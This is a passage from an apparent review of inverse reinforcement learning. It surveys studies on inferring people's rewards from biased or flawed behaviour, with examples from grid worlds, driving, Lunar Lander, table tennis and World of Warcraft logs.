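They ran these agents in three kinds of environment. The first was a set of 20 randomly generated worlds, each with ten situations and two actions. Three situations each carried one of four reward sizes, giving 64 candidate rewards. The second was a five-by-five grid of ice with holes and two reward cells, and the third was a driving simulator.

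In the first two, a simulated observer watched a record of behaviour and updated the probability of every candidate reward exactly by Bayes' rule. Its score was the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it ended up giving to the true reward. This score penalises confident mistakes heavily. An observer who is certain of the true reward scores 0, one who ignores the behaviour and treats 64 candidates as equally likely scores ln 64, or 4.16, and one who gives the true reward a probability of one in a million scores 13.8.

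### Why a flaw can reveal more

When the observer knew the flaw and its strength, seven of the eight flaws had at least one setting in the random worlds that made inference better than it was from a perfect planner. The exception was prospect bias. With records of 30 steps, optimism gave the best inference, followed by illusion of control and Boltzmann noise. The best setting for illusion of control was n = 0.1, which is the opposite flaw. At that setting, the agent treats odds of 80 to 20 as about 53 to 47, so it sees the world as far more random than it is.

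Chan and colleagues compared the flaws at their best settings, which they picked using the results. Extreme settings often made inference worse. The experiment therefore shows that a known flaw can improve inference, but not how often the flaws people have would do so.

A perfect planner's behaviour changes only when the best action changes, so it doesn't show how much better that action is. An observer who knows β can infer this from how often a Boltzmann-rational player chooses each action. Chan and colleagues prove that in some environments a perfect planner's policy carries no information about which reward is correct, while a Boltzmann-rational policy identifies it exactly among any number of candidates.

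The driving simulator shows the same effect with short-sightedness. The simulated driver's goal was to merge into the right-hand lane, where two slower cars were travelling, while keeping up its speed. The four candidate rewards differed only in how much weight they gave to speed. A driver that planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars under all four rewards, but drivers that planned three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake when the weight on speed was high enough.

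The log loss was 1.383 for the seven-step driver, almost exactly what an observer would score without seeing any behaviour (ln 4 = 1.386). For the three-step driver it was 0.690, which means the true reward was given a probability of about one half. An observer would get this score if two of the rewards led to overtaking and two to merging. The behaviour separates the rewards into two groups but doesn't distinguish between the rewards within each group.

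Chan and colleagues also tried a standard method that returns one best estimate of the reward weights. On a scale where 1 means the estimated weights are exactly proportional to the true ones, the estimate scored 0.999 for the three-step driver and 0.350 for the seven-step driver. The search started from the true weights, which favored the method. Good driving is weak evidence that the reward behind it is right, because planning with the poor estimate still scored 86% on a scale where 0% means continuing at constant speed and 100% means the best possible driving.

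### A short-sighted walker

In the icy grid, the walker moves in the intended direction 80% of the time and sideways otherwise. It loses 10 points for falling into a hole and returns to the start after reaching a hole or a reward.

Suppose the larger reward is worth 4 and the smaller one is worth either 0 or 1. A perfect planner detours around the hole to the larger reward in both cases, so its route doesn't show what the smaller one is worth. A walker that plans five steps ahead heads for the smaller reward if it is worth 1. An observer who knows about the five-step horizon can therefore infer the smaller reward's value from the walker's route.

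The same flaw misleads an observer who assumes Boltzmann-rationality. In another layout, a walker that looks at most four steps ahead can see only the reward at the bottom of the grid, so it goes there however good the reward at the top is. The observer concludes that the bottom reward is worth nearly as much as the top one, because a Boltzmann-rational walker would take that route only if it were.

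A simplified calculation shows how large the mistake can be. It treats the walk as one choice between rewards of 4 and 1, without discounting, and sets β to 10, the value that Chan and colleagues' observer assumed in the random worlds. The probability of choosing the lower reward is then about e⁻³⁰, or one in ten trillion. If both rewards were 2, the probability would be one half. A single walk therefore makes the false idea that the rewards are equal trillions of times more credible than the truth.

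In both the random worlds and the driving task, wrongly assuming Boltzmann-rationality harmed the observer's inferences far more than any difference between the flaws did. Sometimes the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour. Part of this comes from measuring error with log loss, which puts no upper limit on the penalty for confident errors. Log loss is still a reasonable measure, because a machine that is confidently wrong about what someone wants is more dangerous than one that is unsure.

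The observer did not need to model the flaw exactly. In many cases, an observer that assumed the right flaw at the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rationality. So did an observer that confused the two kinds of short-sightedness, such as by assuming a low discount factor when the agent had a short horizon.

### How far a small error spreads

A short-sighted walker behaves very differently from a Boltzmann-rational one. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how the inferred reward changes when the assumed human model is only slightly wrong. They measured the gap between assumed and real behaviour by KL divergence, which is 0 when both give every action the same probability and grows as they differ.

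Hong and colleagues first show that when actions vary continuously, as with a steering wheel, they can take any set of recorded actions and construct a simulated person who behaves almost exactly as assumed but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. This person has an unexplained preference for exactly the recorded actions, which disappears if any of them changes even slightly. Hong and colleagues reasonably consider such a person unlikely.

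Their second result bounds the error in the learned reward under an extra assumption, called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that an action which becomes less appealing as a reward rises will not become more appealing again as the reward rises further. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the average divergence, where c measures how sharply the likelihood of the behaviour peaks around one reward. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, so the typical error is at most about 0.2. The assumption can fail in very simple settings. Hong and colleagues give the example of a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when a reward is small or large, but not in between.

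They also bound the divergence that results from a wrong discount factor, but this bound can be too loose to be useful. In the three-situation quest game, with β = 1 and the company reward, their formula gives a bound of about 36 for mistaking a γ of 0.89 for 0.9, but the real divergence is below 0.001.

Their experiments are more informative. They simulated people who were short-sighted, had false beliefs about how the world or the craft responds, or lacked practice. The simulations used grids with a safe reward nearby and a larger one beyond hazards, and Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a craft on a pad. In all of them, small errors in the assumed model of the person came with small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, trained a program to imitate them, and gradually moved the assumed model from a near-perfect pilot towards this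 imitation. As they did so, the estimate of the pad's location improved. Because the better models drew on the same behaviour they had to explain, this shows that a more accurate model improves the estimate, but not how a researcher could obtain one.

These findings look much more hopeful than Skalse and Abate's theorems, in which even a tiny error in γ can ruin the inferred reward. The main difference is the range of rewards allowed. Hong and colleagues assumed that only one reward fits the data, and in their experiments the unknown was a single number, such as the value of the goal or the position of the pad. This rules out the enormous potentials that cause the errors in Skalse and Abate's proof. Inferring a reward is therefore much safer when a researcher can correctly restrict it to a few plausible numbers.

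### Inferring the flaw along with the reward

Assuming the wrong flaw can cause large errors, so a method could try to infer the flaw and the reward together. Evans and colleagues did this for false beliefs and temptation. Their program models many possible people, each with their own preferences, beliefs, level of noise, strength of hyperbolic discounting and degree of insight into their future choices. It then calculates how probable the observed behaviour would be for each person.

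In one example, Alice walks towards a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut store and goes in. If she had wanted donuts all along, she would probably have gone to another branch that was closer to where she started. If Alice knows the area, the program finds two plausible explanations: her choices are very noisy, or she did not foresee the temptation. In the second case, she must value the café more than the donuts, since she set off towards it, but not by enough to resist them when she passed the store.

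Beth takes a long route to the café that doesn't pass the tempting store. She may know that she would give in to temptation, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. Her route alone is consistent with both explanations, so the program treats both as possible.

In the most telling case, one person makes three trips, two to the donut store and one to the café. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café. A version that does not model temptation infers that the person prefers donuts and has to treat the café trip as noise.

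Evans and colleagues compared these answers with human judgements rather than a known reward. They asked 50 people to judge the same three trips, and 54% thought the person preferred the café. The stated margin is 7 percentage points, so this result is compatible with an even split. It suggests that people do not simply equate what someone chooses most often with what that person likes most, but it is weak support for the program's answer. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority.

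Their program can only find flaws that its designers thought to include. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, offer a more general framework with adjustable parameters for features such as optimism and the flexibility of decisions, but a researcher still has to choose the parameters. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the flaw from data instead. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, turning a map and a reward into a policy. They could then adjust the reward until the network's policy matched the demonstrator's.

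Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any reward can explain a demonstrator's behavior if there are no restrictions on how the demonstrator plans. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar tasks. In one version of their method, they also provided the true rewards for some of the tasks. In another, they assumed that the demonstrator was nearly optimal and began by training the network to imitate a perfect planner.

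The twelve simulated demonstrators were a perfect planner and five biased ones, each with and without Boltzmann noise. The score was the percentage of the maximum true reward that an agent earned by planning well with the inferred reward. Networks that assumed perfect planning averaged 67%, and those that assumed Boltzmann-rationality averaged 80%. Learning the demonstrator's flaw raised the average to about 90% when some of the true rewards were known, and to 85 or 86% when none were.

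However, the network was an imperfect planner. When the demonstrator really was perfect, an exact planner scored 98%, while the network that had learned from known rewards scored 87%. Networks better than those of 2019 might close that gap, but they would still need the extra assumptions.

The exact planner also scored well, between 87% and 99%, on demonstrators that were biased but not noisy, although it made no allowance for their biases. This seems to contradict Chan and colleagues' findings, but the two experiments tested the reward in different ways. In Shah and colleagues' task, an agent can do very well by finding the best square and staying there, and a biased demonstrator often ends up on that square anyway. The inferred reward can therefore be wrong about much of the map without lowering the score.

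One variant skipped the initial training on a perfect planner and learned the planner and the reward together. It correctly predicted 72% of a perfect demonstrator's actions in new grids, while no other variant exceeded 64%. Yet planning with its reward earned only 2.6% of the maximum. It had evidently explained the behaviour with a combination of planner and reward that predicted well but left the reward nearly useless for planning. This is direct experimental evidence that a learned reward can be wrong even when the model predicts behaviour accurately in new surroundings.

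### Several demonstrators with different flaws

Comparing people is another way to separate flaws from preferences. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) assume that a group shares one true reward but each member pursues a slightly distorted version of it. They call a person accurate if the distortion is small, and precise if the person's actions are consistent (a high β). Their method estimates the shared reward along with each person's accuracy and precision, and gives more weight to precise people. It also penalises large distortions, because otherwise it could fit all the demonstrations by setting the shared reward to zero and giving each person a private reward.

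In a simulated grid with five flawed demonstrators, Beliaev and Pedarsani's method produced policies that did 30% better on average than those from ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. The advantage was greatest when the demonstrators were precise but inaccurate, consistently pursuing something slightly wrong. On two Atari games, adding recordings of skilled human players to computer-generated ones raised the method's score to 910 in Space Invaders and 9,336 in Q*bert, compared with 755 and 8,182 for a similar method that treated all the recordings alike. Higher scores show better play but do not establish that the learned reward was right. Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the recovered reward only in the grid, and they do not guarantee that their method finds the true one.

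The grid test also favoured the method, because each demonstrator's distortion came from a distribution centred on zero. Each person's error was consistent, but the errors varied randomly across the group and tended to cancel. If some players overvalue team quests by 2 and as many others undervalue them by 2, comparing the players can reveal the preference they share. But if everyone underestimates how long team quests take, the method cannot distinguish that mistake from a shared liking for team quests.

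### People who are still learning what they like

Some errors fade with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who is still finding out what they enjoy, such as a film viewer who tries many genres before settling on thrillers. Its results are mathematical and depend on how the person learns.

In one model, the only assumption is that the person's average shortfall from the best available reward shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn which action is best by copying the person's latest choice, but cannot generally learn how much better that action is. If a player chooses team quests every evening, the record is the same whether they like team quests far more than solo quests or like both equally.

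In the other model, the person makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on their current estimates of reward, which approach the truth over time. An observer who knows β can infer the reward from how often the person makes each choice, and the average error shrinks as the record grows. Suppose a new player picks quests at random for 50 evenings and then picks team quests 73% of the time. The observer infers a reward difference of about 0.47 after 100 evenings and about 0.94 after 1,000, close to the true 0.99. This works only if the person eventually learns what they like. Someone who always underestimates how long team quests take never does, so a longer record does not help.

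### Ranked demonstrations

Another approach asks for information that behaviour does not contain. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) introduced T-REX, which learns from poor demonstrations and a ranking of which were better. *SLOT-V* (2022), which adapts T-REX to judge how easily people can read a robot's movements, describes the training as a classification problem. Given two demonstrations, a neural network adds up the reward along each one, and training adjusts the network until the better demonstration has the higher total. The usual formula is

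P(B better than A) = exp(R_B) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)]

where R_A and R_B are the two totals. This is the Boltzmann rule again, but applied to the comparison and not to the demonstrator's actions. The demonstrator can therefore be clumsy or biased without misleading the method, as long as the ranking is sound.

If a robot staggers forward 1, 2 and 3 metres in three recordings, a method that matches average totals aims for 2 metres. If someone ranks the longer walks higher, the network can learn to reward distance, and a policy trained on that reward may go 10 metres. In tests on three simulated robots, policies trained with T-REX significantly outperformed the demonstrations at every stage for two of them, the running HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. Extrapolation is risky, however, because the longer walks may also have been steadier, and the ranking cannot show whether distance or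 steadiness made them better.

A ranking also removes an ambiguity that observing more behaviour could not. If the player ranks solo evenings above team evenings, that is direct evidence against the idea that 73 team quests reveal a liking for company. Learning from rankings still requires an assumption about how people rank, since they can do it badly or insincerely. But people may well judge an evening more accurately afterwards than when they chose it, particularly when the flaw is temptation or a wrong guess about time.

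A follow-up by Brown, Goo and Niekum, called D-REX, produces the ranking automatically. It trains a program to imitate the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the program's actions, and ranks the noisier versions lower. This replaces people's judgement with the assumption that the demonstrator does better than chance. D-REX helps when the demonstrator is clumsy, because the noisier versions really are worse, but it doesn't help with Alice. Noise would lead her to the donut store less often, and D-REX would rank those walks below the one she regrets.

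## People given a known goal: virtual walking, a lunar lander and table tennis

With volunteers, researchers don't have to simulate human failings such as unsteady hands and wrong ideas about the equipment. The volunteers' goal can come from an experimenter's instructions or from the rules for winning a game, although they may also want other things.

### Instructions in a virtual room

*Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) analysed the movements of 25 students who walked through a virtual room of 8.5 by 7.3 metres wearing a headset. A grey path wound across the room among blue spheres (targets) and red cubes (obstacles). Each student crossed the room four times under each of four instructions: follow the path, follow it and avoid the obstacles, follow it and collect the targets, or do all three. When a student walked into an object, it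 vanished with a fanfare or a buzzer if it mattered to the task, and with a soft pop if it didn't. Nobody earned money for doing well.

An ordinary IRL method would treat the room as one large problem, in which a situation includes the position of every object. The number of situations multiplies with each added object, while a single crossing supplies only about 100 recorded decisions. Modular IRL splits the problem into sub-tasks, or modules, each with its own reward r and its own discount factor γ. The value of a step is then a simple sum over all the nearby objects and the remaining points of the path:

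Q(s, a) = Σ r γᵈ

Here d is the walker's distance from the object after the step, and r is negative for obstacles. The Boltzmann rule turns these values into probabilities, and the computer searches for the rewards and discount factors that make the recorded steps most probable. Separate discount factors let the model describe a walker who looks far ahead along the path but reacts to a cube only when it is close. The formula is simple, but it values each object as if the walker would head straight for it, so it cannot account for planned detours.

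*Modular inverse reinforcement learning for visuomotor behavior* (Rothkopf and Ballard, 2013) introduced the approach and tested it on a simulated avatar that responded only to the nearest object of each kind. Zhang and colleagues included several objects in the model at once, estimated the discount factors from the data, and applied the method to people.

When the students had all three tasks, the average weights, which add up to 1, were 0.398 for the path, 0.422 for avoiding obstacles and 0.180 for targets. The discount factors were 0.936, 0.679 and 0.768 respectively. An obstacle therefore seems to matter more than twice as much as a target, but its lower discount factor means its influence fades faster with distance. If distance is counted in steps of 0.57 metres, the model's grid size, a target counts for more than an obstacle once both are over about seven steps away, so the weights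 alone are not enough to tell which mattered more to the walkers.

The weights matched the instructions well. On average, obstacles had a larger weight when the students were told to avoid them, and targets had a larger weight when they were told to collect them. Individual students' weights changed in the same way. A stricter check took the obstacle weight from the avoiding task and the target weight from the collecting task, averaged the two path weights, and rescaled the result. This gave 0.408, 0.415 and 0.177, all within about 0.01 of the weights fitted to the combined task, so the students seem to have kept roughly the same priorities when the tasks were combined. The weights on objects that an instruction left out were not similarly stable.

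Obstacles had some weight in the learned reward even when the instruction didn't mention them. The students left the path to go round the cubes, perhaps, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, out of a habit formed with real obstacles. A researcher who scored the learned reward strictly against the instruction would count this weight as an error, but it probably describes the students correctly, since people walking around a room have some aims that no experimenter gave them.

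Zhang and colleagues fitted the model to three of a student's crossings, then tested how well it predicted the direction of each step in the fourth, where the objects and path were arranged differently. The table gives the average error. Random guesses would be wrong by 90° on average.

| Instruction | Modular IRL | Rewards copied from the instruction | Bayesian IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the path | 17.9° | 17.7° | 53.9° |
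| Path and obstacles | 27.4° | 27.7° | 53.4° |
| Path and targets | 27.0° | 30.0° | 59.9° |
| All three | 27.7° | 29.8° | 51.1° |

Modular IRL did far better than Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method, but that method had a fixed discount factor and far too little data for so large a problem. The comparison with the copied-reward model is more informative about the weights. That model gave every relevant module a reward of 1, or −1 for obstacles, gave every other module 0, and learned only the discount factors. It predicted about as well as the full model in the first two tasks, and only two or three degrees worse in the tasks with targets. Most of the accuracy therefore came from knowing which objects mattered and how quickly their influence faded. The experimenters knew which objects mattered because they had chosen them, but a researcher studying people's own goals would not know this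 in advance.

### Misjudging the physics of a lander

The students could see where each step would take them. Someone steering an unfamiliar craft may misjudge where it will go, and the mistake can look like a strange preference.

Suppose a craft is falling at 10 metres per second. The player thinks full thrust will slow it by 2.5 metres per second every second, which would stop it within 20 metres, so the player fires the engine at a height of 20 metres. But gravity is stronger than the player thinks, and the craft slows by only 1.25 metres per second every second. It hits the ground at about 7 metres per second. A player who knew the physics and wanted a soft landing would have fired at 40 metres. An observer who assumes this player knew the physics has to conclude that the player didn't mind crashing.

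In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) used people's behaviour to infer what they believe their actions will do. They assumed that people follow the Boltzmann rule, but value each action using their own estimates of the probabilities of its outcomes, T. Ordinary IRL sets T to the real probabilities and solves for the reward, R. Reddy and colleagues instead gave people tasks with a known R and solved for the T that would make their recorded actions close to optimal. A program can then keep those beliefs fixed and infer what the person wants in a new task.

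One known task is not enough to infer a player's beliefs about the controls. If a player only heads for one landing site, the belief that every button leads straight there would explain anything the player does. Using several tasks helps, because the same beliefs must then explain the player's actions in all of them.

Reddy and colleagues showed the effect on rewards with simulated users in a seven-by-seven grid. Each user had mixed up the controls, believing for instance that a button moved them left when it moved them down. A user with this belief who wants to reach the left edge ends up at the bottom, and an observer who assumes they know the controls infers that they wanted to be there. Maximum-entropy IRL failed to learn the users' rewards under that assumption. It learned accurate rewards when given the users' beliefs, which the program had already inferred from tasks with known goals.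 Learning the beliefs and rewards together worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first, which fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour alone cannot separate the two.

The study with people tested the inferred beliefs, not an inferred reward. Twelve volunteers played Lunar Lander for 45 rounds without help and 45 with it, in varying order, with the landing site in any of nine places. They played as though they underestimated gravity, and the physics that best explained their actions ran more slowly than the real game.

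The help came from a program that estimated where the player expected each command to lead, then chose the action that would come closest to that result in the real game. It could do this without being given the intended landing site. With its help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less often (p < 0.0001 for both).

The players' ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, support the idea that they knew what they wanted but failed to get it. Without help, they rated "I understood how to complete the task" 6.42 but "My intended actions were carried out" only 2.75. The second rating rose to 5.25 with help, even though the program was overriding some of their commands.

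It is less certain that false beliefs caused the crashes. A slower game would also suit players who understood the physics but reacted too slowly, and Reddy and colleagues note that people may know the real rules but plan with simpler ones because the real ones are too demanding. The help reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might be useful to almost any beginner. The study did not compare it with a program that only slowed the craft down. The cause of the crashes may not matter much for inferring a reward, since the behaviour model has to include both slow reactions and false beliefs, but it matters a lot for teaching the player.

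The players also seem to have made much the same mistake. The program that helped each new player used physics learned from earlier players' rounds, and this matched what Reddy and colleagues later learned from the new player alone. When the goal is known, researchers can recognize a habit of firing too late as a mistake even if every player shares it, which they could not do by comparing players with one another.

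### A driver who overlooks the ice

People can also go wrong by leaving something out of their plans. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who plans with a simplified picture of the road that contains only some of the objects on it. The probability that the driver uses a particular picture C is

P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − n(C) + H(C))

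V is how well the resulting plan works on the real road, and n is the number of objects in the picture, which matters because attending to each one takes effort. H is the driver's bias towards noticing or ignoring certain kinds of object. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California might tend to ignore ice.

In a small simulated world, reaching the goal earned 100 points, hitting a traffic cone lost 10, and hitting a parked car lost 100 and ended the trip. Driving on ice carried no penalty, but the car slipped sideways on it 40% of the time. Banerjee and colleagues recorded 100 trips by a driver who tended to ignore ice, and asked whether ordinary IRL could explain the trips as a liking for ice. They gave the program all the true rewards and let it add bonuses for driving on ice and adjust the driver's noise and discount factor.

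Even the best fit was poor. The driver had crossed two icy patches about equally often, but the fitted model mostly avoided the second one, wandered more, and sometimes missed the goal. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, but the program had only a few bonuses to choose from. An unrestricted reward could have matched how often the driver took each action while revealing nothing about what the driver wanted. Limiting the reward to a few sensible features at least gives the researcher a chance to notice that something is wrong.

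When Banerjee and colleagues knew the true reward, they could estimate drivers' attentional biases. Across 1,000 simulated drivers, they estimated the biases about ice and cones well but had more trouble with parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers tend to pay attention to parked cars whatever their bias, so their behaviour reveals little about the bias. The method also worked for simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads, where it needed about 12 minutes of driving from each driver. Banerjee and colleagues describe tests on human behaviour as an important next step.

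### Aim and ability in table tennis

Players in a competitive sport share a goal but differ greatly in skill. For *Learning Strategies in Table Tennis using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Muelling, Boularias and colleagues (2014) recorded five inexperienced players and two club players as each played the same opponent, a third club player. Only one of the seven beat this opponent, winning 41 of 75 rallies, and the researchers used that player's match as the expert demonstration. The rackets had surfaces that prevented spin because spin was too hard to measure.

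Most IRL methods require calculating the best play for a trial reward, but nobody had a good enough model of human table tennis to do this. Muelling and colleagues instead looked for feature weights under which the expert's recorded strokes scored higher than the other players'. The features included where the ball bounced, its speed and angle, and its distance from the opponent. Winning the rally had the largest weight, but they left it out of the comparison between players to see how much the other features could explain.

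The expert's reward favoured shots played diagonally to the opponent's backhand side and shots that landed far to one side of the opponent's racket. These preferences fit together, because a sharply angled ball to the backhand pulls the opponent into one corner and makes a later ball to the other side hard to reach. In the results from one of the three methods, the inexperienced players mostly scored well below the expert. The weights used to score each player were learned without that player's data.

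| Game | Average reward below the expert's | Points won and lost |
|---|---|---|
| Naive 1 | 1.16 | 13–33 |
| Naive 2 | 0.07 | 17–33 |
| Naive 3 | 1.24 | 10–33 |
| Naive 4 | 0.86 | 5–33 |
| Naive 5 | 0.71 | 17–33 |
| Skilled 1 | 0.33 | 20–33 |
| Expert, playing cooperatively | 0.50 | |

All of the players were trying to win, so these gaps don't show differences in what they wanted. Naive 2 scored almost the same as the expert but still lost heavily. Muelling and colleagues suggest that this player may have chosen shots on the same principles as the expert but executed them badly, though they acknowledge that the features may have missed some other difference. Skilled 1 controlled the ball well but made less effective choices, perhaps because this player was used to relying on spin.

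The study made aim and ability even harder to separate by treating the place where the ball landed as the player's choice. Suppose two players aim every ball at the backhand corner, and the better one hits the corner 8 times in 10 while the other hits it 4 times in 10. A Boltzmann model with β = 1 that treats each landing place as intended gives the better player a preference for the corner of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and the other player a preference of ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. The negative value implies that the second player would rather hit the ball somewhere else, when the two players differ only in their control of the racket.

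The last row of the table is the best evidence that the learned reward also responds to aims. In that game, the expert and the opponent were trying to keep the rally going for as long as possible. The expert's skill was the same as before and only the assigned goal had changed, yet the average reward fell by 0.50. That is more than the gap between the expert and Skilled 1, so the size of a gap alone doesn't show whether it comes from a different aim or a different level of skill.

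The learned weights also describe what one winner did in a single match against one opponent, who may have had a weak backhand, so they provide little evidence about strategy in general. The results depend on how the researchers measure reward. In one version, which used the stroke just before the end of the rally, both Naive 2 and Skilled 1 scored higher than the expert.

### A useful reward taken from a weak player

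In *Human Apprenticeship Learning via Kernel-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rucker, Watson and colleagues (2021) tried to use a good player's reward to improve other people's play. In their 15-second web game, players used the mouse cursor to touch as many targets as they could. About five targets appeared every second, and each disappeared after one second.

The researchers learned rewards from a strong player, who had touched 64 and 58 targets in two games, and from a weak one, who had touched 20 and 21. The rewards depended on features such as a target's position and the speed of the cursor. The researchers then used one of these rewards to change how many points each target was worth, and showed the value by how fully the target was filled in. New players tried to score as many points as possible, but the researchers judged them, without telling them, on how many targets they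 touched.

In the first experiment, with 1,078 players, one of two rewards learned from the strong player seemed to help. Players given that reward touched 35.1 targets on average, compared with 31.9 for players whose targets were all worth one point (p = 0.035). But the groups had played at different times, so the comparison was not fair. The second experiment randomly assigned 2,021 players to groups, and the rewards learned from the strong player made no significant difference.

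In the second experiment, only the reward learned from the weak player helped, raising the average from 33.1 targets to 35.1 (p = 0.034). The effect is small and the evidence for it is weak, because Rucker and colleagues tested four rewards without correcting for the number of tests. The experiments therefore give little support to the idea that a reward learned from an expert can teach beginners, although they suggest that some learned rewards can improve people's play.

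If the effect is real, it shows that a reward can be useful without being anyone's motive. Rucker and colleagues calculated how a computer would play if it pursued the weak player's reward well, and found that it would touch more targets than even the strong player did. The reward evidently did not capture whatever had kept the weak player at about 20. The researchers had also edited it for the new players by removing negative values and limiting the largest ones, so the points on the screen differed from the reward that IRL had inferred. They doubt that rewards learned from people represent what those people find rewarding, and prefer to treat such rewards "simply as information about behavior".

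### From assigned goals to chosen ones

Assigned goals are a reasonable minimum test. If a method cannot tell that people told to avoid red cubes are avoiding them, there is little reason to trust it to weigh motives that nobody assigned. But inferring goals is much easier in these experiments than in ordinary life, because the experimenter knows nearly everything that matters in the task, the goal stays the same throughout, and a session is usually too short for anyone to get bored or change their mind.

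A match is also weak evidence about values when the experimenter supplied the goal. The students in the virtual room gave about 40% of their total weight to a grey path, but hardly any of them would follow one for its own sake. The weight on avoiding cubes is better evidence of an aim the students brought with them, because it appeared even when nobody had asked them to avoid cubes. Researchers could look for more such aims by varying or withdrawing the instructions and seeing which weights remain.

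Assigned goals may be most useful for measuring how well people carry out their intentions. The weaker of the two imagined table tennis players hits the backhand corner 4 times in 10 when aiming for it. A coach can measure this in practice by telling the player where to aim, but can't learn it from a match alone. If 4 balls in 10 also land there during a match, the player may well be aiming for the corner every time. If only 2 in 10 do, the player is probably aiming for it about half the time, as long as balls aimed elsewhere rarely land there.

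This works only if people pursue their own goals the same way they pursue assigned ones, and they may not. A player may be more careful or more tense in a match that matters. Beliefs can also change with practice, but the method of Reddy and colleagues assumes they stay fixed. In the model of Banerjee and colleagues, what a driver notices depends partly on what is at stake, so a driver who overlooks ice on a simulated errand might notice it when there is a child in the back seat.

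## World of Warcraft: weighing five motives from game logs

Most online games let players choose their own goals. In World of Warcraft, a role-playing game with millions of subscribers, they can raise a character's level, fight other people in arenas, explore, or spend time with friends. *Beyond Winning and Losing* (Wang, Sun and Zheng, 2018) used IRL to estimate how much weight players give to five motives. A revised version (2019) weakened the assumption that players choose optimally and reported much higher accuracy.

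Both versions use the same records. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2011) collected them for *World of Warcraft Avatar History Dataset* by keeping a character online on a Taiwanese server from January 2006 to January 2009. Every ten minutes, a program listed everyone online in that character's faction, the Horde. The dataset covers 91,065 characters, and Wang and colleagues put the number of players at over 70,000. Each entry gives a character's level, race, class (such as warrior or priest), guild (a club of players) and zone. It doesn't record what the player is doing in the zone, or with whom, so the only choice in the model is whether to stay in a zone or move to another. The number of zones available ranges from a few to over a hundred.

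### Five motives and how the logs measure them

The motives come from Nick Yee's *Motivations of Play in MMORPGs* (2005), a survey of 3,000 players of other online role-playing games. Yee asked them 40 questions about how and why they play, and grouped answers that tended to go together into ten motives. Wang and colleagues used the five that they could observe often in the logs.

| Motive | Meaning in the survey | Measure in the logs | Weight |
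|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Levelling quickly, gaining power and wealth | Levelling speed, divided by the average speed | 0.40 |
| Competition | Enjoying contests with other players | Number of visits to battlegrounds and arenas | 0.10 |
| Relationship | Forming lasting, meaningful friendships | Time spent in the current guild | 0.21 |
| Teamwork | Preferring to play in a group | Number of recent visits to battlegrounds, arenas, dungeons, raids and zones held by the rival Alliance faction | 0.16 |
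| Escapism | Relaxing and avoiding real-life problems | Length of the recent session, combined with the number of days in a row the player has logged in | 0.12 |

Levelling speed is clearly part of what Yee means by advancement, but some of the other measures are much less closely related to the motives they're meant to measure. The competition and teamwork measures also overlap, because a visit to a battleground counts towards both. Only visits to the other kinds of teamwork zone can separate the two.

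### Finding the weights

Wang and colleagues first treated each motive as if it were the only one. For each situation and zone, a neural network estimated how much of that motive's reward a player would collect by going to the zone and then pursuing nothing else. The network learned this from the recorded moves, so the researchers didn't need a working copy of the game. They then added the five estimates together with unknown weights:

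Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … + w₅Q₅(s, a)

The weights cannot be negative, and they add up to 1. Modular IRL, the method applied to the walkers in the virtual room, adds values in much the same way.

Adding the estimates exaggerates the value of keeping options open. Suppose a crossroads leads to two zones, one worth 10 for advancement and nothing else, the other worth 10 for teamwork and nothing else. If both motives have a weight of one half, the crossroads gets a value of 5 + 5 = 10. But the player can only go to one of the zones, so the crossroads should be worth 5. Wang and colleagues corrected their predictions by relearning the combined value with the final weights, but those weights still came from the uncorrected sum.

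To find the weights, the researchers assumed that players choose the best available action. No weights could make this true of every recorded move, so they gave each move a slack equal to the amount by which it falls short of the best alternative, or 0 if it is already the best. A linear program then finds the weights with the smallest total slack. Slack accounts for mistakes and random play, but also for any move made for a reason outside the five motives.

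Suppose the player choosing between team and solo quests values only company and gold, with weights w and 1 − w. A team quest always brings 1 more unit of company than a solo quest. A solo quest brings 1 more unit of gold on ordinary evenings and 3 more on bonus evenings. If the player always picks the team quest on ordinary evenings and the solo quest on bonus evenings, any w from 0.5 to 0.75 fits without slack. If the player also goes solo on one ordinary evening by mistake, that choice falls short of the team quest by 2w − 1, so the program returns w = 0.5, where the shortfall is zero.

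At w = 0.5, the two quests are equally good on ordinary evenings. Because this method, like others, assumes optimal choices, it can explain a player who mixes the two quests as indifferent between them. The logs contain many trade-offs, so no single set of weights is likely to make the options equal in all of them. Even so, the method favours weights that make the alternatives look similar.

### Predicting the next move

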